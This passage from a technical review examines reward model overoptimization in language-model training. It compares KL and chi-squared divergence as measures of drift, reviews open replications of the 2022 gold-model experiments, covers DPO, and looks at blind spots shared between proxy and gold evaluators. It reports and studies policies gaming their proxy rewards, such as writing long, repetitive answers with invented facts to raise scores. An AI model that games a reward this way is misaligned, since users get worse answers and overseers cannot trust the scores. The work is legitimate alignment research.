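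How much this affects the results of Coste and colleagues depends on whether ℓ is the log ratio of a whole response or of one token, which they do not specify. Most of their runs stay below a reported KL divergence of 150. Under the normal assumption, a reported 150 would correspond to about 16 nats if they squared the log ratio of whole responses, and to about 120 nats if they squared each token's log ratio and summed over a 256-token answer, the longest they allowed. In practice the divergence is probably concentrated on a few tokens, which would make the error in the per-token case larger.

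The position in nats of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning peaks is therefore uncertain, and so is any comparison with the curves of Gao and colleagues. Squaring the log ratio of whole responses would also cancel the effect of the square-root axis, because the square root of K + K²/2 is nearly proportional to K when K is large. The problem doesn't affect the gold scores after a fixed number of training steps, which Coste and colleagues use for many comparisons, or their KL penalty, which they calculate from the plain log ratio.

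An experimenter can reduce the noise without this bias. At each position in a sampled response, both models give a probability for every possible next token, so the experimenter can calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions exactly. Summing these values over positions and averaging over responses gives an unbiased estimate that is never negative.

The summed KL divergence also grows with response length. At 0.3 nats per token, a policy's divergence from the initial policy is 60 nats after 200 tokens and 240 nats after 800. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training, which would have roughly quadrupled the KL divergence even if the divergence per token had stayed constant.

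### Why the axis is a square root

If the proxy scores of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, exponential tilting raises their mean by some amount m without changing their spread. The KL divergence K between the two distributions is m²/(2σ²), so m = σ√(2K), and doubling the gain m takes four times the KL divergence. Plotted against √K, the gain is a straight line, and overoptimization appears as a bend away from it.

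The gain σ√(2K) is also the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved for normally distributed gold scores. Their proof starts from an inequality that holds for every positive t:

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-n comes close to this limit when the proxy is perfect. For example, the average maximum of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24, and the limit at the corresponding KL divergence of 5.9 nats is 3.44. The square root does not depend on normality, because Aminian and colleagues give a bound of R_max√(K/2) for any distribution of scores between 0 and R_max. For small changes in the probabilities, the square root holds more generally still, because KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

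Gao and colleagues chose the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In their runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grew roughly in proportion to the steps. This suggests that the policy kept moving in much the same direction. If the updates had moved it in unrelated directions, KL divergence would have grown only in proportion to the number of steps, because the squared distances would have added up.

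### Equal KL is not equal pressure

The 2022 experiment showed that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. The policies of Wang and colleagues all moved at least 112 nats, a distance that would take best-of-n about 10⁴⁹ draws. If a nat represented the same optimization pressure for both methods, the gold score should have collapsed long before the end of training, but it only levelled off.

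Gao and colleagues explain the difference by how the methods search. Best-of-n stays near the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with log n. Each reinforcement-learning update starts from the previous policy, so the changes accumulate, including changes that affect neither score. Suppose that training teaches a policy to open every answer with a phrase that the initial policy used 1% of the time, and changes nothing else. That habit adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of divergence, slightly more than best-of-256 does, and may not improve the answer. Because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, a change that helps on one prompt can also alter responses to others.

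PPO's clipping rule slows this drift from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

Even without training, two selection methods can reach the same win rate at different KL divergences. By the proxy's scores, best-of-19 beats a random response from the initial policy 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 2.0 nats. The alternative that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat keeps sampling until a response clears a score threshold. Setting the threshold at the top 10% also gives a 95% win rate, with a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, but needs only 10 draws on average instead of 19. Best-of-n therefore limits drift better but takes more computation.

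The toy policy in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* allows an exact comparison. Its five outputs have the following values:

| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The example compares exponential tilting and best-of-n with a restricted method that can shift probability in only one fixed direction, as a crude stand-in for changing a prompt. The restricted method multiplies the probabilities of a to e by exp(−t), 1, exp(t), exp(1.5t) and exp(2t), and renormalizes them. The true reward under best-of-n peaks at n = 8, where the exact KL divergence is 1.11 nats (the formula gives 1.20). Setting the other two methods to the same divergence gives:

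| Method at 1.11 nats | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilting | 0.778 | 0.666 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| Restricted shift | 0.774 | 0.607 |

The proxy rewards are nearly identical and in the order theory requires, with tilting highest. The true rewards differ by up to 0.07 because the restricted method gives output e more than twice the probability that best-of-8 does. So even at equal KL divergence and almost equal proxy reward, the true reward depends on which overrated outputs a method favors. This example has only five outputs, so it doesn't show how large such differences are in language models.

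A larger KL divergence can even come with a smaller error. In another example from the same paper, three outputs are initially equally likely, the true reward is always 0, and the proxy overrates only the second output, by 1. The proxy–gold gap starts at 0.33. Shifting the policy toward the first output by 0.28 nats reduces the gap to 0.15, while shifting it toward the second by only 0.013 nats raises the gap to 0.40.

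*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also gives a bound that holds for every method. If the proxy's error always lies within an interval of width M, the gap can change by at most M√(K/2). The gap can never change by more than M, so the bound is informative only when K is below 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 19.

KL divergence is more useful within one method, where the 2022 trends were clean, than across methods. Comparing methods at a fixed KL divergence is still reasonable when the question is how much improvement each offers for a given drift from the initial policy. Beirami and colleagues care about drift because a policy that stays close to the initial one should keep most of its abilities.

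### Proxy score and training steps

Optimization directly raises the proxy score, and the 2022 experiment found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when compared by proxy score than by KL divergence. Wang and colleagues use the proxy score to define a capture index, the share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match. The index exceeds 1 when the gold score falls. They calculate it only when the proxy gain is at least 0.25 standard deviations, because the ratio is unstable for smaller gains. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the index rose from 0.07 after 50 steps to 0.39 after 600.

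The index needs no estimate of KL divergence and applies to both methods, but its value depends on how the experimenter puts the two scores on a common scale. Because it averages over the whole run, it can still be well below 1 when the gold score has just started to fall, so it cannot replace a plot of the curve. Different proxies can also reach the same standardized score by rewarding different things.

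Training steps are easy to record but hard to compare across studies. Dubois and colleagues saw PPO peak after 40 to 80 steps, whereas Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000, and for 6,000 with their largest proxy because optimization was slower. Batch size, learning rate, KL penalty and policy size all change the effect of a step. After the same number of steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy of Gao and colleagues had moved less far in KL divergence than their 1.2-billion-parameter one. Steps are a reasonable axis for runs that differ only in the reward, and they indicate how much compute training used.

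### Rare errors and chi-squared divergence

A limit on KL divergence also gives little protection against a rare response with an enormous proxy error. Suppose the initial policy writes a nonsense string once in a billion responses, and the proxy overrates it by 10,000 points. The string adds only 0.00001 to the initial policy's average proxy score. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 100 points on average, yet its KL divergence from the initial policy is only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2.

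The KL divergence stays small because each response contributes the logarithm of the increase in its probability, multiplied by its new probability. If a policy makes a response 10 million times as likely, the logarithm is about 16 nats, but if the policy writes that response only 1% of the time, it adds only about 0.16 nats. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed enough to grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity, a policy can choose rarer and rarer errors, write them less and less often, and still raise the proxy score without limit as the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Kwa and colleagues therefore argued in 2024 that a KL penalty cannot be relied on to prevent this kind of failure. With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, the proxy score gained per nat shrinks as the responses get rarer, so a KL limit does bound the damage.

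Chi-squared divergence charges much more for rare responses. For the current policy π and the initial policy π_init, it is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)} - 1$$

The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 in the example. If the proxy's error has finite variance under the initial policy, limiting this divergence also limits the damage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can change by at most the error's standard deviation under the initial policy times the square root of the divergence.

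For best-of-n without ties, integrating the square of n·vⁿ⁻¹ and subtracting 1 gives a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. This is about 127 for best-of-256 and about 30,000 for best-of-60,000. Chi-squared divergence is therefore nearly proportional to the number of draws, while KL divergence grows roughly with its logarithm. Aminian and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence plus 1 to measure how well the initial policy covers the top-scoring responses. In the limit of strong selection, this quantity equals 1 divided by the total initial probability of all responses tied for the top score. They also cite a method by Huang and colleagues that uses chi-squared regularization to limit overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

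Chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It is the average of e^ℓ over the current policy's responses, minus 1, so a few responses with large log ratios ℓ determine the result. At a KL divergence of 100 nats, the average is far too large to estimate accurately from a few hundred responses.

The heavy-tail argument matters in practice only if such errors exist and optimization finds them. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined had roughly light-tailed scores. A response that appears once in a billion draws would turn up in only about 0.006% of best-of-60,000 searches, and reinforcement learning cannot reward a response that the policy never samples. A policy might still reach it gradually if training first raises the probability of similar responses.

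## Do the results reproduce with open models?

OpenAI did not release the models from its 2022 study, so other researchers repeated the experiment with public ones. In most of these replications, the gold score rises and then falls, and larger proxies and more preference data usually help. Two other findings from 2022 look less general: that proxies learn almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, and that the policy's size hardly matters.

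### A testbed made of public parts

Coste and colleagues followed the 2022 design closely but used open models and data. Someone repeating their experiment would take these steps:

1. Download the Alpaca dataset, which contains 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, in the version that AlpacaFarm divides into parts for each stage of training.
2. Fine-tune a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models, on 10,000 of the answers. This is the initial policy.
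3. Fine-tune Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same answers. Then replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The resulting proxies have 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters.
4. Have the initial policy write two answers, of at most 256 tokens each, to each of 46,000 instructions. Label the pairs with AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. Keep one copy of the labels intact and flip 25% of them in another.
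5. Train each proxy for five passes over the pairs, and repeat with five random seeds.
6. Optimize against the proxies with best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 and with 3,000 steps of PPO, and score the answers with the gold model.

The conference version by Coste and colleagues links to the code on GitHub, which is useful because the published settings leave gaps. For example, the paper lists a batch size of 32 for training the proxies, but one pass over the 46,000 pairs took 359 steps, or about 128 pairs per step.

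The code is public but hardly maintained. It has an MIT license, which permits free reuse, and was last updated on January 16, 2025, according to OpenTrain, a site that tracks code for research papers. According to RepositoryStats' *tlc4418 / llm_optimization*, the project began in December 2023 and had only six commits by early 2025. Anyone using it now will probably need to update it for current software.

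### What the rebuild confirmed

Coste and colleagues varied the proxy's size with the number of pairs fixed, then the number of pairs with a 44-million-parameter proxy. Both sets of best-of-n curves followed trends similar to those of Gao and colleagues. PPO runs with different amounts of data also agreed with the 2022 results, and overoptimization increased as training continued.

Overoptimized policies gave long, repetitive answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single proxy gave the right airport. It then described two nonexistent commuter rail lines and called the airport a hub in almost every sentence that followed.

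The reproduction is qualitative, because the team compared the curves' shapes and reported no values for α and β. They also used only one policy size, so they couldn't test its effect.

The best-of-n result also depends on label noise. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall with hard labels. Coste and colleagues found this fall difficult to observe with the amount of sampling they could do, so they flipped 25% of the labels for their reproduction plots. They had about half as many comparisons as Gao and colleagues, which should have made the fall easier to see. The testbed therefore only weakly supports the 2022 result under its original labeling rule. The gold model, the prompts and the model family all differed from 2022, and the experiment can't show which of them made the fall harder to see.

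The KL penalty behaved roughly as expected from the 2022 study. For a single proxy trained on noisy labels, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced the final gold score. If the penalty works like early stopping, too strong a penalty stops the policy before it makes most of its gains.

### Other groups' versions

Other researchers have reused parts of this testbed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) keeps the AlpacaFarm gold model, uses a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and runs PPO for 6,000 steps. It justifies the small policy partly by the 2022 finding that policy size did not affect the shape of the curve. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) keeps the AlpacaFarm instructions and the 25% label noise, and uses models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

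Studies that share a gold model are not independent replications, because any quirk in its preferences would affect all of them.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) provides a more independent check. Its gold model is based on Llama 3 8B and was trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and 20,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons labeled by GPT-4. The proxy is based on TinyLlama, a much smaller model. PPO still overoptimized, and it did so earlier when the proxy was trained on the 20,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons than when it was trained on the larger UltraFeedback set. This fits the 2022 finding that more data helps.

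A much smaller testbed is possible if the gold evaluator judges only one simple quality. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), the gold model is a classifier that estimates the probability p that a film review is positive, and the gold score is 2(p − 0.5), which ranges from −1 to 1. A policy based on Gemma, Google's family of open models, writes two continuations for each of 12,000 review openings. The experimenters add random noise to simulate a human choice and train the proxy reward model on 10,000 of the resulting pairs. This takes little compute, but positive sentiment is a much simpler target than answer quality, so the proxy may make fewer errors than it would in a test of general instructions.

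### How much do more comparisons help?

The 2022 study found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model and tested it with open models.

In their model, there is a large collection of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. An annotator compares M pairs before knowing which prompt will come up. A policy then sees the labels and the prompt and chooses a relevant response. If the policy stays within K nats of the initial policy, its average gain over μ satisfies

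$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Either the KL divergence K or the data limits the gain, whichever limit is reached first. The limit from K is the bound σ√(2K) derived earlier.

The limit from the data follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one without that information gives an average reward of μ. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, which on average exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response that nobody compared.

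Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the possible gain slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the data limit is 2.3 for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), which is 8.7 nats for 300,000 comparisons. With a smaller K, the policy doesn't reach the full gain the data allows. With a larger K, the bound allows no further gain, and a real proxy may be overoptimized.

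The bound is nearly tight when K and M are both large, since Aouad and colleagues can construct a dataset and a policy whose gain is within a factor of about √2 of it. The upper bound is the same for hard labels and for labels sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities.

The theory does not explain why the gold score falls. In the team's construction, the proxy score of a response equals its expected gold reward given the labels. Optimizing that proxy harder cannot reduce the expected gold reward, so the gain levels off. The gold score falls only if the proxy systematically overrates some responses, as trained proxies do.

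### Testing the rule

Aouad and colleagues trained their Qwen3 proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n reached at any n on the 128 test prompts. They fitted these peak gains with a + b·f(M), where f(M) was √(log M), log M, √M or M. They did the same with exponential tilting in place of best-of-n.

R² measures how much of the variation in peak gain a formula accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. Under exponential tilting, the results included:

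| Proxy | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Hard | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Sampled | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Sampled | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Hard | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The √(log M) fit had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with hard labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 with sampled labels, across all proxy sizes and both methods. The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M.

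The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. Over the range tested, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and √(log M) is almost linear in log M. If the two formulas are matched at both ends of that range, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. A statistical test distinguished them for the 1.7B and 4B proxies with hard labels but not for the 0.6B proxy, and with sampled labels log M fitted the 0.6B proxy slightly better. It is safer to conclude that gains grow roughly as either log M or √(log M), where M is the amount of data.

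The fit also tests only the shape of the rule. Because a and b are free parameters, it does not test whether the gain is as large as the bound allows, and nobody measured p. Taken literally, the model would predict no gain, since no response to a test prompt appeared in the training comparisons. The proxies improved the answers because they generalized across prompts, and p represents that ability only crudely.

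Choosing n by the gold score on the test prompts makes the peaks somewhat optimistic, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. A developer without a gold model would also not know which n to choose. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or have people check the gold model's scores, and they leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

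### Methods without a separate proxy

Some popular training methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which relies on a mathematical relationship. Under the usual KL penalty with weight β, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_init(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt,

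$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy is therefore its own reward model, and there is no proxy score to plot against the gold score.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether quality still rises and then falls. They trained Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions, and tried seven values of β for each. In place of a gold model, GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with the dataset's reference summaries, and the policy's win rate served as the gold score.

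Under all three methods, the win rate still rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the initial one. Policies with weak penalties often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and got worse as training continued. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and a dataset of assistant dialogues. IPO was the least prone to the decline, and its 6.9-billion-parameter policy showed little or none.

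Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to the loss, which leaves the probabilities of unseen responses largely undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one label for the first over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that splits evenly between those two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which nobody has evaluated.

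People labeled the training pairs but GPT-4 judged the results, unlike in a standard gold-model experiment, where one model does both. Some of the decline could therefore come from differences between human and GPT-4 preferences. With 256 test prompts, each GPT-4 win rate also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the repetition of the pattern across methods, sizes and penalties is more convincing than any one curve.

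The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't favor either formula.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses DPO to train a policy on the choices of a separate proxy judge. The policy writes fresh pairs of stories throughout training, and the judge picks the winner of each pair. The policy's final gold rating was usually below its peak, by an average of 60 Elo points with judges that answered immediately and 130 with judges that reasoned first.

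### Comparing the open testbeds

| Study | Gold evaluator | Proxy | Policy | Labels | Optimizer | Code released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | Pythia, 7M to 1.3B | Pythia, 1.4B | Hard, with or without 25% flipped | Best-of-n, PPO | Yes |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 win rate | None | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Human | DPO, IPO, SLiC | Builds on public DPO code |
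| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Qwen3 judge, 32B | Qwen3 judges, 0.6B to 14B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Gold judge's verdicts | DPO on fresh pairs | Yes |
| Aouad and colleagues | Llama-based reward model, 70B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | Qwen3, 4B | Hard or sampled | Best-of-n, exponential tilting | None mentioned |

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* has public training code and numerical results, but an exact rerun may not be possible because the settings of some runs were not kept. For example, the original description limits responses to 2,048 tokens, but the surviving launch script limits them to 1,500.

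The most consistent finding is that optimization eventually stops raising the gold score. The score fell in Coste and colleagues' testbed, in the Llama-based one from 2025 and under DPO, but it plateaued in Wang and colleagues' three-family testbed of October 2026. The benefits of more data and a larger proxy also recur. In the story-writing experiment, a fitted trend gave 136 more Elo points for each doubling of the size of a judge that answered immediately, and gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

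Held-out accuracy predicted results poorly in several of these testbeds. Among policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no relationship between how often a policy's implied reward agreed with the labels and how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries. In the story-writing experiment, training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy on held-out pairs produced a better policy than training with a later version that had 82.3%.

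The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons does not appear in Aouad and colleagues' results. Their best-of-n fit for the 0.6B proxy used ten models, about three of them trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the gain had stayed flat up to 2,000 comparisons and then risen along the fitted curve, R² would have been about 0.96, but they report 0.992. This argument is weaker for the 4B proxy, whose R² is 0.972.

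The effect of policy size depends on the setup. Larger policies trained with DPO and related methods were less prone to overoptimization, but in these methods the policy is also the reward model, so this agrees with the 2022 result for larger proxies. The story-writing experiment is a fairer test of policy size because it varied only the policy and kept the judge at 4 billion parameters. When the judge reasoned before answering, gold ratings peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of the roughly 460 steps for the smaller ones. This contradicts the 2022 finding that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. When the judge answered immediately, larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

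None of the four testbeds in the table repeats the 2022 study's most quantitative result, that α and β change smoothly with proxy size. The evidence for that result still comes from one family of closed models.

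## Do the proxy and the gold model share blind spots?

The proxy and the gold model probably share some blind spots, but none of the testbeds described so far measures how much these overlap. The two models usually learn from similar text and use similar networks, and the proxy also learns from the gold model's labels. If both overrate the same kind of response, as with the bulleted list in the bread example, optimization raises both scores without improving the answers.

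### A model of shared error

Let t be the true quality of a response, s an error that both models make, u an error that only the gold model makes, and v an error that only the proxy makes:

$$\text{gold} = t + s + u, \qquad \text{proxy} = t + s + v$$

Suppose the four terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and t has variance 1 while s and v have variance 0.5 each. The proxy score then has variance 2. Selecting responses with a proxy score one unit higher raises each of its components, on average, by that component's share of the variance, which is 0.5 for t and 0.25 each for s and v. The average of u doesn't change, because the proxy score doesn't depend on u. True quality therefore rises by 0.5 and the gold score by 0.75. The gap between the proxy and gold scores is 0.25, half the 0.5 gap between the proxy score and true quality.

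With variances T, S and V for t, s and v, the gains per unit of proxy score are

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{T}{T+S+V}, \qquad \text{gold gain} = \frac{T+S}{T+S+V}$$

The gold score overstates the true gain by a factor of 1 + S/T, here 1.5, whatever V is. More labels from the gold model shrink V but not S. If V fell to zero, the gold score would rise as fast as the proxy score and the plot would show no gap, although a third of that rise would still be false. Gao and colleagues' regression formula gives the 0.75 correctly because it treats the gold score as the truth.

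In this model true quality always rises with the proxy score, but it could fall if the shared error grew faster than the real gains. In the earlier best-of-n example, the gold score is 0.8d − 0.2d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose 0.1d² of this score is shared error, so true quality is 0.8d − 0.3d². The gold score peaks at 4 nats, or about best-of-147. True quality peaks at 1.8 nats, or about best-of-16, and by 4 nats it has fallen from 0.53 to 0.40, so a developer who stopped at the gold peak would lose a quarter of the achievable gain.

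The harm from shared blind spots depends on how a researcher uses the gold score. If the gold model only stands in for a labeler with arbitrary preferences, its errors are some of those preferences. A shared background makes them unusually easy for the proxy to learn, so overoptimization looks milder than it would with human labels. If the researcher takes a higher gold score as evidence that a policy or remedy would please people, exploiting shared errors counts as an improvement.

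### Common pretraining

Researchers suspected that reward models share errors even before the 2022 overoptimization study. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles of reward models from a single pretrained model, giving each member a new, randomly initialized final layer and its own random half of the preference data. If members make different mistakes, they should disagree most where they are wrong.

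To test this, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human comparisons, sampled labels from its predictions, and trained the ensemble on a subset of those labels. Later gold-model experiments used a similar design. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error against the oracle was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement predicted error only weakly. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because the members shared a pretrained model, but they did not compare the ensemble with one whose members were pretrained separately.

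Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of T5, an open language model, at each of three sizes. The versions differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs.

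The team selected responses by best-of-n with one reward model and scored the winners with the others. On Reddit summaries, best-of-64 raised the selecting model's average score by 2.21 at the largest size, 3 billion parameters. The gain on the same summaries was 1.96 (89% as large) when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 (76%) when scored by models from other runs. This gap did not shrink steadily with scale. It was 15 percentage points at the smallest size, 19 at the middle size and 13 at the largest. Part of the gain measured by an evaluator from the same pretraining run therefore disappears when the evaluator comes from another run.

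Even 76% may be too high, since the models from other runs still had the same architecture, text corpus and preference data. The team also found that all the models in an ensemble can reward the same bad habit. The experiment used reward models of equal size trained on human labels, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a small proxy and a large gold model.

Reward models also keep some preferences from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading public reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models based on Gemma did, while the Gemma models favored words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers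 traced this difference to the pretrained models that the reward models were built from.

They then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data with identical settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two families narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to bring them together. Even after 100,000 pairs, a gap remained between Qwen-based reward models and the other two families.

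Since the labels were the same, at least one model in each such pair must have departed from the preferences in the data. Two reward models from one family are likely to depart in the same direction, and agreement between them would hide the error. The evidence covers only two dimensions of value and very short answers. Christian and colleagues also did not optimize a policy against their models, so their results do not show how much training would amplify the difference. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that a large set of preference labels erases the effect of the base model.

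### Common data, architecture and labels

Two reward models can also learn the same error from shared preference data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are sensitive to the writing style of particular model families, and that those families dominate widely used open preference datasets. It predicts this bias in any reward model trained on such data. A gold model and a proxy trained on these datasets would both favor those families' styles, even if their base models differed.

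Eisenstein and colleagues found a sign of shared blind spots when they compared two evaluators. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences as the smaller ones. The other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those preferences and was prompted to judge pairs of responses. After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, with the win rate falling as KL divergence grew. The team concluded that an evaluator trained on the same data as the reward model can overestimate a policy. The two evaluators also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the data may not be the whole cause.

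Splitting the preference data between the evaluator and the reward model is not enough either. The team cites an earlier experiment with two reward models trained on separate halves of the preferences, but suspects that it understated the problem because both models were pretrained on the same data.

There is only indirect evidence on architecture, from models that answered questions rather than scored responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models on public benchmarks. When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even across developers, which is a concern for experimenters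 who pick the strongest available gold model and the strongest available judge.

In a gold-model experiment, the proxy also picks up errors from the gold model's labels, and changing the proxy's family cannot remove this source of shared error. Suppose the gold model overrates answers that end with a summary. This starts as part of u, the gold model's own error. Because the labels favor these answers, the proxy learns to overrate them too, and the error becomes part of s, the shared error. The better the proxy learns the labels, the more of u becomes part of s.

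Reading the training pairs for obvious signs of a bias may not be enough to rule out such transfer. The evidence comes from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a teacher model's preference passed to a student through unrelated generated data, such as numbers, even when the two models had different initial parameters, pretraining data, sizes or architectures. The result is only an analogy, because preference labels carry much less information than generated text, at most one bit per pair.

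### Three model families compared

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues ran the most careful test of family effects so far. They asked whether a policy gains an advantage when the proxy comes from its own model family. The idea comes from economics, where a regulator who used to work in an industry may favor its firms, or the firms may know how to exploit the regulator. With reward models, favoritism would raise every score by a fixed amount, while exploitation would make the part of the proxy gain not backed by the gold model grow faster during optimization.

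The team used their Qwen, Llama and OLMo policies and proxies, with all proxies trained on the same mixed pool of pairs. They also compared the proxies at matched accuracy so that a difference in quality wouldn't be mistaken for a family effect. They tested all nine combinations of policy and proxy with best-of-n sampling up to n = 256.

Proxies gave their own family's responses a premium over the gold score that was 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations larger than the premium from other families' proxies. A single unselected response already received an extra 0.11 to 0.14, and selection hardly changed it. At n = 64 the team found:

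| Training pairs per proxy | Extra premium for own family (standard deviations) | Share of proxy gain not matched by gold, average | Same-family share minus cross-family share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 42% | −0.2 points |
| 20,000 | 0.17 | 25% | +2.7 points |
| 80,000 | 0.12 | 17% | +0.7 points |
| Matched accuracy | 0.11 | – | +0.6 points |

A fixed premium is harmless under best-of-n, because every candidate comes from the same policy and gets the same premium. It would matter when comparing policies from several families by their proxy scores. Increasing the preference data from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs cut the unmatched share by 25 points, while the difference between families never exceeded 2.7 points.

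Part of the premium came from familiarity. All the proxies overrated responses to which their base models assigned high probability, and this effect was stronger within a family. After the team adjusted for the gold score, the premium averaged 0.06, but it ranged from 0.11 for Llama to −0.05 for OLMo. A single figure of 0.1 therefore leaves out the differences between families, and three families is a small sample to generalize from.

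Best-of-n can only pick among responses that the initial policy already writes. To test whether a policy could learn to exploit a related proxy, the team also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama policies against proxies from each family. At 4 nats, close to the limit of their best-of-n runs, the unmatched share differed by only 0.2 points between same-family and cross-family pairings (95% interval −10 to +10). The difference stayed within about 2 points up to 64 nats.

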